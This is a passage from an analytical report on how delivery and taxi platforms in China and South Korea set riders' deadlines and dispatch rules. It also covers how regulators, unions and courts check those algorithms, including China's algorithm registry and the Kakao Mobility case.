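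At Meituan, riders who are repeatedly late and fall below the required score must take training or stop accepting orders for a time. The Shanghai regulator says riders can earn points back by studying. Yicai reports that new riders get "exemption cards" to help them adapt to the rules.

A suspension can cost a rider more than the old fines. Suppose a rider delivers 40 orders a day at 6 yuan each, and the old fine was 3 yuan per late order. A day without work costs the rider 240 yuan, as much as 80 late orders did under the old rule. If Meituan suspended riders for a day after every 100 late orders, the new rule would be milder than the old one, but if it did so after every 20, the rule would be four times as harsh, although no deduction would appear on any payslip. The actual threshold and the length of the suspension therefore matter more than whether the penalty is called a fine. Xu (2026)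 similarly argues in *取消超时扣款折射治理温度* that riders will remain under pressure unless platforms are open about how they deduct points and when this starts to affect orders.

It is less clear whether riders who are occasionally late also get fewer orders afterwards. The editorial *为平台取消超时罚款叫好* (Qin, 2026) applauds the change and reassures customers that deliveries won't slow down, because punctuality still affects a rider's priority for orders and the size of the rewards. If so, a loss of orders has replaced part of the fine.

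The Shanghai regulator describes Meituan's system differently. It says Meituan scores riders on activity, service, contribution and safety, and that dispatch depends mainly on the safety score. Riders with low safety scores get fewer orders or compulsory training, while those with high scores get priority. This could favour a rider who stops at red lights, even if that makes them late. But the regulator also lists "service performance" among the factors Meituan uses in this grading, so lateness may still count.

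For riders who are often late, Meituan's own rules replace the fine with a possible loss of orders. For other riders, the evidence conflicts. To find out, researchers could compare how many orders the system offers riders just above and just below a threshold, in the same district at the same hour. Riders could collect much of this data from their own phones if they knew where the threshold was.

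Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*, did fieldwork with ride-hailing and taxi drivers in Beijing, Wuhan, Zibo and Wuhu. They found that ride-hailing drivers commonly worked to keep up the weight that the platform gave their account, a habit known as 养号 ("nurturing the account"), and that their pay no longer matched their effort. The paper is critical of the platforms and does not cover meal riders, but it describes the kind of pressure that a score can create without any fine.

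Some cash fines also remain. A crowdsourced Meituan rider in Chaling, a county in Hunan, complained that the platform had taken 50 yuan on 30 October 2026 for marking an order as delivered too early (*投诉美团平台不合理扣款*, 2026). Meituan rejected the rider's appeal in the app, and the county's market regulator then mediated a settlement. This is a single case and the fine wasn't for lateness, but it is related to delivery deadlines because a rider who is running late has a reason to press "delivered" early.

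### Changing the deadline itself

A company can abolish all late fines without giving riders more time or changing how it assigns orders. Luo Jiankang, a rider interviewed by Yongpai, no longer panics at red lights because a few minutes' delay won't cost him money. Huang Lixiang, another rider Yongpai interviewed, is usually on time, so the change made little difference to him. He would like five to ten more minutes per order.

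Some measures of 2026 do change the promised time. In a second letter, the Shanghai regulator (*对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复*, 2026) wrote that the city's main platforms had set a minimum time limit of 30 minutes for assessing riders on short deliveries. This is easy to check, because one short order with a 25-minute limit would disprove it. However, the letter doesn't define "short", and 30 minutes is no longer than the limit a Meituan rider complained about in 2021 for trips of up to two kilometres, so the minimum prevents further cuts but gives that rider no extra time. China National Radio lists a trial of a 30-minute limit among the measures Meituan has yet to carry out, so the rule evidently doesn't apply everywhere yet.

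Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD agreed in August 2026 to calculate delivery times in Beijing using an average electric-bike speed of no more than 15 km/h. They also agreed to allow more time when one rider passes an order to another, and to stop deducting service points when slow restaurants cause delays, according to Qianlong's *美团、淘宝闪购、京东外卖将率先集中在京落地“红灯停表”* (2026).

The speed limit matters most because it is a fixed, public number, and Meituan's 2021 explanation gave no such number. Outsiders can use it to calculate the minimum riding time for a trip in Beijing, but not the time the platform allows for preparing the food or climbing stairs.

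China National Radio reports that Meituan's system also adds time automatically in more than 30 situations, such as when a kitchen is slow or a customer doesn't answer the phone. According to Phoenix Tech, Meituan has changed how it assigns orders to keep difficult ones away from new riders. An outsider would need Meituan's logs to see how often either change applies.

### Stopping the clock at red lights

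Riders can check one change on each order. On 31 July 2026 Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale began a trial in Suzhou that extends the delivery deadline by the time a rider spends at red lights. By 17 August trials had also started in Wuxi, Qingdao and parts of Beijing, according to Sixth Tone. Traffic police supply live signal data, and Meituan's app combines it with the rider's position, direction and route to detect when the rider is waiting at a light. During the wait, the app shows a countdown to the green light and a message that it is recording the time. After the delivery it shows the order number, the total wait and the new deadline. A rider can time the waits with a watch and compare the sum with the total in the app.

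Riders can't tell from the phone whether they have more time than before the trial. A Meituan manager told the Beijing News (*“红灯停表”试点征求建议*, 2026) that the company's estimates had allowed for red lights since 2022, though imprecisely. In June 2026 Meituan was still describing a method that added the average wait at each junction. Suppose the old deadline included one minute for lights. Ziniu News gives the average addition under the new system as 63 seconds per order, so the rider gains only three seconds if Meituan removed the old minute when it introduced the new system, and 63 if it left the minute in. The app would display the same addition in both cases, so the rider would need records of the starting deadline for the same trip before the trial to tell which had happened.

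Even the full 63 seconds is far less than the five to ten minutes Huang asked for. Multiplying the average by the day's orders would overstate the time riders gained, because one wait extends the deadline of every affected order a rider is carrying. If a rider has four such orders, a one-minute wait at a red light adds four minutes to the total.

Riders may put part of the gain into extra work. Meituan's project manager in Beijing told the Beijing News that some riders in Suzhou had taken on more orders after two weeks of the trial. The manager presented this as good news, which it is for riders who want more income. Cheng Baojun, a rider at the same meeting, asked whether waiting at lights would count towards the fatigue limit. Meituan forces riders offline after 12 hours with orders in hand, so the answer affects how much they can earn. The company also reported that red-light running kept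 falling in Suzhou's two trial areas, but the article gives no rate.

### The figures offered as proof

According to Yongpai, the rate of late orders rose by only about 0.8% in some trial cities after the fines ended, while the rate of complaints fell by 12%. The article attributes these numbers only to "data", without naming the source, the cities or the period. The 0.8% could also be either a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If 5% of orders were late before, a relative rise would bring the share to 5.04%, while a rise of 0.8 percentage points would bring it to 5.8%, or about a sixth more late orders.

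The two results are hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues found that late orders are much more likely than others to draw a complaint, so more lateness should have led to more complaints. Yongpai suggests that calmer riders give better service, but it is just as plausible that platforms changed what they count. Meituan's head of rider protection told China National Radio that riders who report a problem as it happens can have the related bad reviews removed. Automatic extensions also make the lateness figure harder to interpret, since an order that was late under the old deadline may be on time under the new one. Neither number is good evidence about the effect of ending fines without definitions of both measures and a comparison with cities that kept fines.

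A third figure can be traced to Meituan, which disclosed in June 2026 that riders' waiting time per order at certain restaurants had fallen by 18% from a year earlier, Phoenix Tech reports. The company had given these restaurants a free device called 出餐宝 to reduce delays in preparing meals and had adjusted its dispatch rules. The figure covers only trial restaurants, and Phoenix Tech reports no comparison with similar restaurants outside the trial. If Meituan picked unusually slow restaurants, some would have improved anyway. The original waiting time isn't given either. An 18% cut would save 54 seconds on a five-minute wait but nearly three minutes on a 15-minute wait. The figure concerns the device and dispatch changes, so it can't support the claim about fines.

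### Who checks the agreements

In March 2026 the union federation, the labour ministry and two business associations issued trial guidelines for negotiating platform rules and algorithms. Workers must have at least five representatives. Legal Daily's *拟推动18家重点平台召开协商会议* (2026) reports that the platform company's own union selects them under the guidance of a local or industry union, with preference for people long active on the platform. The core subjects of negotiation are the assignment of orders, pay and commission, hours and rest, time estimates and routes, and assessment, including rewards and penalties.

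If each of the 18 platforms had only the minimum number of representatives, 90 people would have represented 25 million workers, or about one for every 280,000. The preference for long-serving workers also makes it less likely that workers suspended or driven out by the points system would take part. The federation did gather opinions more widely, at 68 meetings. Yan Tian, a labour-law scholar at Peking University, told Yicai that the main innovation was requiring platforms to disclose and explain their algorithms to some extent, which makes it possible to negotiate about them.

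In August the federation expected the agreements to cover 25 million workers, and in November it announced that they covered more than 25 million, as Legal Daily's *18家重点平台企业全部完成协商签订协议* (2026) reported. That figure shows little about results because it counts the people who work through a platform that has signed, whether or not anything changes for them.

In April the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued broader guidelines on new forms of work. Platforms must consult unions or worker representatives about their algorithms, agree to negotiate if a union asks, and supply the information needed. They must also display new work rules for at least seven days before applying them, according to The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers*. Such notices would help outsiders date a change, which has been hard to do with fines for late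 deliveries. The target date for broadly standard practice is 2027. The Next Web considers it a real advance that these rules come from the Central Committee and the State Council, since earlier guidance came from ministries, but notes that the public text is vague about enforcement.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reported in May 2026 that platforms had inspected themselves and made 63 improvements. A count like this gives a small change to a help page the same weight as a longer deadline, and the companies were judging their own work. The regulator has been more cautious than the union about late penalties. According to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), the regulator said that platforms had "reduced or removed" them.

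Shanghai's regulator has regularly collected riders' grievances since 2025 and found that a large share concerned fines and deductions, including those for lateness. A fall in such complaints would be useful evidence, but the regulator's letter gives no numbers and doesn't explain how it established that the deductions had stopped. When asked about a shared data system for the industry, the regulator replied that platforms regard their data as a core competitive asset and are reluctant to hand it over, and that sharing it lacks an adequate legal basis.

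The unions are therefore mainly responsible for monitoring the agreements. The federation promises an expert committee, follow-up checks and a second round of negotiations in major cities. Tang Hongmiao, a law professor, told China National Radio that the March guidelines also provide for publishing results and evaluating them regularly. In November, the federation published only a summary of selected commitments. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it promoted the negotiations and now has to judge whether they worked.

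Chinese commentators worry most about what happens at branches and contractors. Xu warns that work there may carry on as before even if headquarters changes the rules. Qin fears that local outlets will keep deducting money under another name after head offices forbid fines. The federation evidently takes this seriously, because the second round is meant to extend the agreements to branches and to the firms that employ riders on the platforms' behalf.

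Any check of the platform's software could miss these deductions. Meituan's system might record no fine for a late order while the contractor that runs the delivery station deducts the same amount from the rider's monthly pay. To detect this, an inspector would have to compare what the platform paid the contractor for each rider's orders with what the rider received, both before and after the change.

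## China's algorithm registry: what companies file and what it shows

Meituan chose what to publish when it explained its delivery times in September 2021. Since 1 March 2022, Chinese law has required many companies to describe their algorithms in a government registry. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the registry under rules on "algorithmic recommendation" that it issued with the industry and police ministries and the market regulator.

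The rules define recommendation broadly enough to include software that dispatches workers, along with feeds, rankings, search filters and tools that generate content. Article 20, the one article on workers, requires companies that dispatch work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to "establish and perfect" their algorithms for assigning work, pay, working time and rewards (English *Translation* by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). It sets no numerical standard and, unlike the July 2021 guidance, doesn't mention delivery deadlines. It also has no penalty of its own, because Article 32 leaves violations to other laws.

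### Who must file, and when

Article 24 applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, advise companies to read these terms broadly. In their experience, a service may qualify if it is open to the general public or lets users post comments or messages. The meal delivery apps Meituan and Ele.me both filed.

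A company must file within 10 working days of launching a service. It must supply its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a report assessing its own algorithm, and the text it proposes to publish. If the filing is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number. The company must display that number in its app or on its website, with a link to the published entry. Xie and Zhao found that the process usually took two to three months because companies often had to correct or add material.

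The rule on changes matters most for checking a claim about a new objective. A company must update its filing within 10 working days when "a change occurs in the filed information". A company with a vague filing has to update it less often, because it can change the algorithm a great deal without making the description untrue. Suppose the company with the invented dispatcher had filed the sentence "the system considers delivery time and rider speed". It could raise w, the weight on rider speed, from 0.5 to 1, or cut it to 0.1, and the sentence would still be accurate.

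The unpublished part of a filing may be more specific. If a company's report to the regulator lists its weights, a new weight would trigger an update, but only officials would see that update.

### One delivery algorithm, field by field

The regulator published its first list in August 2022, with 30 algorithms from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to The Star's *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022). Meituan's dispatch system is number nine on that list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022). The entry gives the algorithm's name and type, the company that owns it, the three apps that use it, and a one-sentence description of its main use, which is to calculate when an order should arrive and match riders to orders.

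That sentence was true of the system *Renwu* described in 2020, and it would also be true of a system that gave every rider an extra hour. It doesn't mention riders' safety scores, which affect dispatch, according to the Shanghai market regulator's letter of May 2026. Meituan could have introduced those scores at any time without making the sentence inaccurate.

Ele.me's line, number 20, covers only Fengniao, its app for crowdsourced riders. According to this line, the algorithm matches orders to riders who have ample time and are already going that way. This is closer to a promise, but the company decides how much time is ample. The line also doesn't mention promised delivery times, so Ele.me could have shortened every deadline without contradicting it.

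Each line has a longer public entry. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) found that these entries are usually one page long and contain six short answers. They also studied the registry's user manual, whose screenshots show part of what companies submit only to the regulator. The table combines their findings with the list of required documents in a Guangzhou city government guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, and applies them to a dispatch system.

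| What the company files | Who sees it | Would a changed weight show? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, type, owner and apps | Public | No |
| Basic principle | Public | Only if the text names the factor and its importance |
| Operating mechanism | Public | Only if the change breaks a rule stated in the text |
| Where the company uses it, and for what purpose | Public | No |
| Each training data set and its source; any use of personal data | Regulator | No, though a new data set would |
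| Report assessing the algorithm's security | Regulator | Possibly; the required contents are not public |
| Sections on "algorithm strategy" and risk prevention | Regulator | Possibly; the manual shows only the titles |
| Signed pledge; account of the company's security staff and rules | Regulator | No |

The operating mechanism is the most useful public field. In its entry, Meituan states that it makes four estimates of the delivery time and promises the customer the longest. If Meituan switched to the average of the four, the entry would be false until the company updated it. But the entry would stay accurate if newer data shortened all four estimates, which would also shorten the promised time.

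Most entries are less specific. Sheehan and Du quote Weibo's entry for its list of trending searches, which says that Weibo adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, and multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". They point out that an outsider could more or less have guessed this. The entry also doesn't define the units, so Weibo could double the weight on searches by counting each one twice, and the published formula would stay the same.

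The video service iQiyi gives a little more detail in *爱奇艺算法备案情况公示* (2024), its own copy of its filings. Its recommendation system predicts how likely a user is to click on a video, then applies filters, a control for variety and rules set by staff. A reader who had kept the old text could notice if iQiyi replaced predicted clicks with predicted viewing time, but not if it halved the weight on variety.

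A company can describe its objective without committing itself to much. Hema, Alibaba's grocery chain, has published *盒马骑手配送算法原理及信息处理情况说明*, an account of its rider algorithm under the same headings as a registry entry. Hema promises never to be guided by the shortest time or the "strictest algorithm", the phrase from the 2021 guidance, and says the shortest delivery time is not the algorithm's goal. It lists delivery time, distance, route and workload among the factors the system considers, but gives no weights. The invented dispatcher with w at 0.01 would fit this description, because its score would no longer consist of delivery time alone, but it would still pick the plan that makes the rider average 28 km/h.

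### A change that the registry did not show

Shanghai's market regulator reported a more substantial change in *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), its reply to a city councillor who had asked about platforms' responsibility for traffic accidents. The regulator said delivery platforms had removed from their algorithms' training data any orders that riders completed in an obviously too short time or that involved traffic violations.

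This addresses the cycle that *Renwu* described. If five trips take 22, 26, 30, 34 and 48 minutes, dropping the fastest raises the average from 32 minutes to 34.5. The effect depends on the platform's cutoff, and the regulator doesn't specify one. A rule that removed only trips under 15 minutes would leave this average at 32. Platforms also can't exclude trips with violations that nobody recorded.

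The registry has a field for training data, but a company could remove some orders from a data set without changing its name or source. The change became public because officials had been running a campaign against problems with platforms' algorithms since late 2024, and because a councillor asked. The regulator doesn't say whether it examined the data or relied on what the platforms told it.

### Whether officials see the code

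Some early readers of the registry thought it gave the government far more. Interconnected's *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have* called the first list "quite monumental" because it believed the filings gave a major regulator access to companies' algorithms. It also argued that the regulator effectively had TikTok's algorithm, since ByteDance shares technology between TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin.

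Sheehan and Du looked at the forms and concluded that companies do not appear to hand over algorithms or code. They say further reporting supports this. Their evidence is better, although the manual doesn't show every page of the form. They also doubt that the regulator has enough experts to interpret what it receives, and cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simple language when they met its officials.

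Officials can get more information under Article 28, which obliges companies to keep network records, cooperate with inspections and provide the technical help and data that officials need. An inspector could ask Meituan for its old and new weights. Article 29 would require the inspector to keep commercial secrets confidential, so the public might learn only that an inspection had taken place.

### Generative AI and a second kind of filing

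The registry grew slowly at first. After the initial 30 algorithms, the regulator added more in batches, including 39 in April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert. In June 2023 it published a separate list of 41 algorithms for "deep synthesis", a legal category that largely overlaps with generative AI.

Measures issued in July 2023 extended the filing duty to public chatbots and image generators. Their text repeated the existing requirement, but in practice officials began running a second, parallel system. Bit Wise describes both in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk that draws on official documents and on interviews with several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. According to these sources, the original algorithm filing was fairly easy and largely a formality. Public generative models also had to pass a second filing, in which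 officials tested the model and could send it back for further training several times.

According to the Guangzhou guide, the company assesses its model, then submits documents and test accounts to the provincial internet regulator. If the model passes the province's tests, the national regulator reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A product that merely connects to a model already on file needs a lighter registration, without the security assessment report.

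Companies must give officials two test accounts, one with their extra content filters on and one with them off. Officials can therefore test the model separately from its filters, which Casper and colleagues said outside testers could not do. According to Bit Wise's sources, however, officials mainly test whether the content is politically and legally acceptable.

A dispatch algorithm does not generate text or images, so companies normally complete only the easier filing for it. Officials have a procedure for testing systems before public release, but there is no sign that they use it on the software that sets riders' deadlines.

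Two scholars of Chinese AI policy cited in Bit Wise disagree about how strict the second filing is. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now only have to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that officials treat the process more like a licence, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. For public chatbots, Bit Wise's own findings and the Guangzhou guide fit Sheehan's view better. Zhang may still be right about some firms, since the lawyers said that procedures kept changing and could differ between companies.

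Bit Wise's sources also disagreed about what provincial offices do. Some said the offices run their own tests, while others said they just pass the papers to Beijing. The Guangzhou guide shows that Guangdong's provincial office does run tests, but other provinces may work differently.

The regulator counted 190 successful filings of generative models by August 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, but it does not publish failures. According to Bit Wise, the news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the process, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer them to the public. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can adjust the model and try again. The totals therefore show how many models officials have accepted, but not how many they stopped or how much they made companies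 change.

### Dutch and British registers

The Netherlands and Britain also keep public registers of algorithms, but these cover government bodies rather than companies. The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022. Britain first published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to describe their tools, in November 2021. It made the standard compulsory for central government departments in February 2024.

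The Dutch and British registers have both had large gaps. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out. They named 433, of which only about 5% were in the register. In Britain, parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, almost a year after the standard became compulsory.

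The Court of Audit could measure the gap because it could ask every organisation for a list to compare with the register. Outsiders can make a rougher comparison in China because they know which apps exist. Interconnected noted that the first Chinese list omitted the online retailer JD and all ride-hailing companies, although dispatch is the core of the ride-hailing business.

Accuracy is harder to check than completeness. Both European registers depend on public bodies to describe their own systems and keep the entries current, and the Court of Audit, in its count, did not test whether the published descriptions were true. A Dutch entry shows when its text last changed, which helps readers compare it with an announcement. The only date information in the Chinese filing numbers appears to be the year. Numbers on the 2022 list have 22 near the end, and iQiyi's 2023 number has 23 in the same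 place.

### Holding a company to its filing

A company can be penalized for a false filing, which gives filings a clear advantage over blog posts. Under Article 33, a company that obtains its filing by submitting false material or hiding relevant facts loses the filing and receives a warning or public criticism. In grave cases, officials must also suspend the service's information updates and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A company that fails to update its filing risks the same range of fines if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is grave. Meituan delivers more than 60 million orders a day, so the maximum fine is about 0.0017 yuan per order for one day's orders, though a suspension could cost it far more.

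Anyone, including riders, may report a violation. But riders see only the final deadline, so they could not prove that Meituan had stopped using the longest estimate. The regulator could demand the other estimates under Article 28.

Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, describes disputes among Chinese legal scholars over the legal nature of a filing, unclear limits on what companies must submit, and weak public disclosure. He wants the law to treat filing as an "administrative fact", meaning roughly that the state records something without granting a right. On that view, a filing number proves only that a company submitted a description, and a company that presents the number as official approval is claiming too much.

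More specific entries would give outsiders something to test. If Meituan's registry entry included the 15 km/h limit it has accepted in Beijing, the company would have to file an update within 10 working days of changing the limit. Riders could then report the company for any promised delivery time that would require riding faster than that.

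## Kakao Mobility: two inspections of one taxi dispatch system

China's registry publishes descriptions of algorithms, but companies keep the code. In South Korea, two groups of outsiders inspected Kakao Mobility's taxi dispatch system in much more depth. Their findings, announced in September 2022 and February 2023, seemed to contradict each other.

Kakao Mobility runs Kakao T, South Korea's main taxi app. Since March 2019 it has also run a taxi franchise, Kakao T Blue. Passengers can pay a fee of up to 3,000 won for a Blue taxi or make an ordinary call for free. Any medium-sized taxi, including a Blue one, may answer an ordinary call. The app handles more than 90% of ordinary calls, according to a note by the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, for the OECD's *Monopolisation, Moat Building and Entrenchment Strategies* (2024).

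In 2020, taxi organizations complained to the regulator that Kakao was steering ordinary calls to its own franchise, Lee reported in *Fair Trade Commission Begins Sanctions on 'Call Steering'*. Kakao denied this and said its dispatch system served passengers and treated all drivers alike.

Seoul's city government tested the dispatch system from outside and published the results in February 2022. Franchise taxis answered about four in ten ordinary calls, according to Lim, in *'Kakao Taxi' Selects Long-Distance Passengers*. That share is hard to interpret unless we know how many of the free taxis nearby belonged to the franchise. On weekday nights, only 23% of calls for short trips out of the centre found a taxi, about half the rate for long trips, probably because drivers who could see the destination were turning down short fares. This result helps Kakao, which said its dispatch rule was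 meant to discourage such refusals.

### From the nearest taxi to the most willing driver

According to the regulator, the system chose drivers mainly by estimated arrival time before April 2020. From mid-April 2020, the first offer of a call also depended on the driver's acceptance rate, the share of past offers the driver had accepted. Lee reports in *'Secret Preferential Treatment for Own Employees' at Kakao Mobility* that drivers with a rate of at least 40% or 50% got priority.

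Accepting a call means something different for each group of drivers. The app assigns calls to franchise drivers automatically, because the franchise promises passengers that no driver will refuse them. Other drivers see the destination and have five seconds to decide whether to accept.

Suppose 100 available taxis are spread evenly around a district, and 20 of them belong to the franchise. The system offers a call to the nearest taxi with an acceptance rate of at least 50%. All 20 franchise drivers meet that threshold, but only 8 of the other 80 do.

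| | Franchise | Other taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Free taxis | 20 | 80 |
| Taxis with an acceptance rate of 50% or more | 20 | 8 |
| Share of first offers if the nearest taxi gets the call | 20% | 80% |
| Share of first offers under the acceptance rule | 71% | 29% |

This rule uses only two inputs, the minutes to the passenger and the acceptance rate. It is neutral in the sense that a franchise taxi relabelled as an ordinary one would get the same offers if its acceptance rate stayed the same. But it favours the franchise because the app does not ask franchise drivers for consent, so joining would raise an ordinary driver's acceptance rate above the threshold even if the driver disliked short trips as much as before.

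### The company's committee

Kakao Mobility formed a review body, the Mobility Transparency Committee, in January 2022. Its members were outside experts in big data, artificial intelligence and transport, including Kim Jin-hee, a professor at Yonsei University. But the committee belonged to the company under investigation and, unlike the regulator, had no legal power to demand records.

Its access was still unusually good. Kang reports in *Kakao T Announces No Discrimination Based on Franchise Status or Distance* that the members reviewed the dispatch logic and source code, analysed more than 1.7 billion calls from the previous six months, and made unannounced checks of the live server. The server checks help because a company whose code is reviewed could otherwise show inspectors one version and run another.

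On 6 September 2022 the committee announced that it had found no logic that discriminated by franchise membership or trip length. Kang reported in *KakaoT Dispatch Algorithm Claims No Discrimination... So Why Does Boarding Difficulty Persist?* that no variable in the dispatch process separated franchise taxis from ordinary ones. There is no good reason to doubt that this accurately described the code in 2022. But the invented rule above would pass the same test and still give the franchise 71% of first offers.

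Code review is good at finding an explicit instruction, such as a bonus for franchise taxis, or ruling one out in the version under review. It is much worse at finding a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. To recognize acceptance rate as a proxy for franchise membership, a reviewer has to know how the driver's app and the franchise contract affect each group's rate, and both may lie outside the dispatch code.

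Reviewers can fill part of this gap by using call records for two separate checks. They can check whether a franchise taxi and an ordinary taxi with the same acceptance rate, at the same distance, are equally likely to get an offer, which would expose a hidden bonus. They can also compare each group's share of offers with its share of free taxis, which would expose the effect of a proxy. A system can do perfectly on the first check and still do badly on the second.

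Reviewers also see only the versions of an algorithm they are given. The committee's data on taxi calls came from 2022, two years after the rule changed. The regulator's figures on rides and income end in July 2021, so the two sets of data don't overlap. In spring 2022, Kakao also faced allegations that it had changed its algorithm in mid-2021 to prepare for the regulator's investigation. The company denied this, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility Denies Algorithm Change Claims... Directly Refutes Fair Trade Commission Allegations*. It said it had introduced its AI dispatch system in March and April 2020 after long preparation, and that nobody could rush through a change of that size. A dated history of the code, unlike a review of the current version, would show who was right.

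### What the regulator found

The regulator inspected Kakao's headquarters, and its examiners sent the company their case on 25 April 2022. After two plenary sessions it announced its decision on 14 February 2023. It objected to three dispatch rules, which Lee, in *Kakao Mobility's 'Secret Preferential Treatment'*, lists:

- From 20 March 2019 to mid-April 2020, a franchise taxi that could arrive within a set time got the call, even if another taxi was closer.
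- From mid-April 2020, acceptance rate was a major criterion.
- The system gave franchise drivers fewer trips under one kilometre, or none, because such trips pay little.

The 2019 franchise priority would count as discrimination under any definition, because it refers directly to membership. The committee's finding doesn't contradict the rule's existence, because, by the regulator's dates, the rule had ended more than two years before the committee reported.

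Kakao Mobility countered that the franchise priority and the short-trip rule were temporary tests that it had applied to all taxis regardless of membership, Choi reports in *Kakao Mobility Faces 'Heavy Fine' Blow, Takes Strong Administrative Lawsuit Stance*. It also accused the regulator of picking, from many experiments, the ones that looked bad for ordinary drivers. That objection is fair if Kakao tried dozens of rules for a few days each, but less convincing for a rule that ran for almost 13 months, if the regulator's dates are right.

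The two sides also disagree about when the dispatch system began using acceptance rate. The company says it has considered the rate since 2017, two years before it had a franchise to favour. Both accounts could be true if the rate had a small weight at first and became a threshold for priority in 2020. The regulator's case about motive depends on that change, so the rate's weight before 2020 matters more than the year it was introduced.

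The regulator had evidence that it could not have found by reading the code. In a work chat, Kakao employees wrote that the regulator would catch them if it became known that franchise drivers got priority. The messages are strong evidence that some staff saw a legal risk, but weaker evidence about the acceptance rule, because "priority" describes the 2019 rule better and people can worry about a regulator without believing they are doing wrong.

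Kakao had also checked the effect of the acceptance rule before introducing it, and found that about 73% of dispatches went to franchise drivers. The company therefore knew which group would gain. The figure probably comes from a trial or a sample, because the franchise had only 1,507 taxis at the end of 2019, far too few to serve 73% of ordinary calls nationwide. The size of the advantage is hard to judge without knowing what share of the taxis in that sample belonged to the franchise.

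From May 2019 to July 2021, franchise drivers completed between 35 and 321 more rides a month than other drivers, and earned between 1.04 and 2.21 times as much. The company replied that this comparison ignored differences in working hours and effort. It has a point, because drivers who can't refuse calls will complete more rides even under a neutral rule. The regulator's charts also count only income earned through Kakao T, which leaves out other drivers' fares from street pickups and rival apps. A better comparison would have been offers per hour for drivers waiting in the same area at the same time.

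By the end of 2021 the franchise had grown to 36,253 taxis, and its share of the country's franchise taxis had risen from 14.2% to 73.7%. The regulator argued that better calls had attracted drivers and squeezed out competing franchises. The growth is consistent with that account, but drivers joining for other reasons could also explain it.

The regulator provisionally fined Kakao 25.7 billion won, twice the company's operating profit for 2021, and set the final fine at 27.1 billion won (about €19 million). It also ordered Kakao to remove discriminatory elements from the system and report back within 60 days. Kakao could still use acceptance rates but had to calculate them fairly.

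Giving ordinary drivers a fairer chance is hard to do without making dispatch less efficient. Kakao could, for example, compare each driver's acceptance rate with the average for the driver's own group. An ordinary driver who accepts 60% of calls, when most ordinary drivers accept 30%, would then rank above a franchise driver who accepts 95%, the usual rate for franchise drivers. But the system would then offer more calls to drivers who are more likely to decline them.

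### Seven seconds and a longer drive

Kakao's best argument is that a driver's acceptance rate is a good predictor of whether the passenger will get a taxi. If nearby drivers each accept 30% of calls, three offers in a row will all fail about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), while a single offer to a driver who accepts 95% fails one time in twenty. The passenger doesn't care whether the driver comes out of diligence or because a contract requires it. The company's chief executive, Ryu, went further, arguing that treating drivers who pick and choose the same as those who work hard would be "reverse discrimination", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission’s Decision on Kakao Should Also Consider Its Efforts*.

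The company reported that after April 2020 the share of calls that found a taxi rose by nine percentage points and that it matched 18 million more calls a month. The average wait for a match fell from 15 seconds to 8. The regulator answered that the taxis now came from farther away, so passengers waited longer to be picked up. It considered the pickup wait more important than the matching time.

Both sets of measurements can be right. A taxi travelling at 20 km/h covers only 39 metres in seven seconds. If the new rule sends a taxi from 500 metres farther away, a passenger who would have found a taxi anyway is worse off.

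The nine-point rise matters much more, because those passengers might otherwise have had no taxi. It also complicates the regulator's measure. Suppose that of 100 callers, 70 used to get a taxi after an average of 5 minutes. Under the new rule they still do, and 9 more get one after 8 minutes. The average pickup time rises to 5.3 minutes even though nobody waits longer than before. To tell whether passengers really wait longer, researchers would have to compare similar calls at similar times under each rule.

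The company's figures compare periods before and after April 2020 with no comparison group, even though the pandemic was changing demand for taxis at the time. Kakao could have run the two rules side by side in matched districts.

The regulator also treated the secrecy as evidence against the company. Its examiner argued that if the change was meant to improve the service, Kakao should have told drivers about such an important condition of their work. The company answered that the algorithm was a trade secret and that an unannounced change did not prove a hidden purpose, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility "Regret Fair Trade Commission's 'Call Steering' Judgment... Plans Administrative Lawsuit*. The argument about purpose is reasonable, since companies often change software without announcing it. But drivers who don't know that refusing calls lowers their future offers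 can't respond by refusing fewer, which weakens the claim that the rule was meant to discourage refusals. Kakao did publish an explanation of the system and its variables in April 2022, two years after the change.

### In court

Kakao Mobility sued in July 2023. On 22 May 2025 the Seoul High Court cancelled both the fine and the order, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*. The company said the ruling confirmed that it had not discriminated between franchise and other drivers.

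According to a more guarded summary by the Korean law firm Yoon & Yang in Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025), the court found it difficult to conclude that Kakao had discriminated. The court apparently reasoned that the system chose drivers by how likely they were to accept, that franchise drivers took calls without seeing the destination, and that Kakao had not intended to favour one group. These reasons apply better to the acceptance rule than to the 2019 franchise priority, which, according to the regulator, used franchise membership directly.

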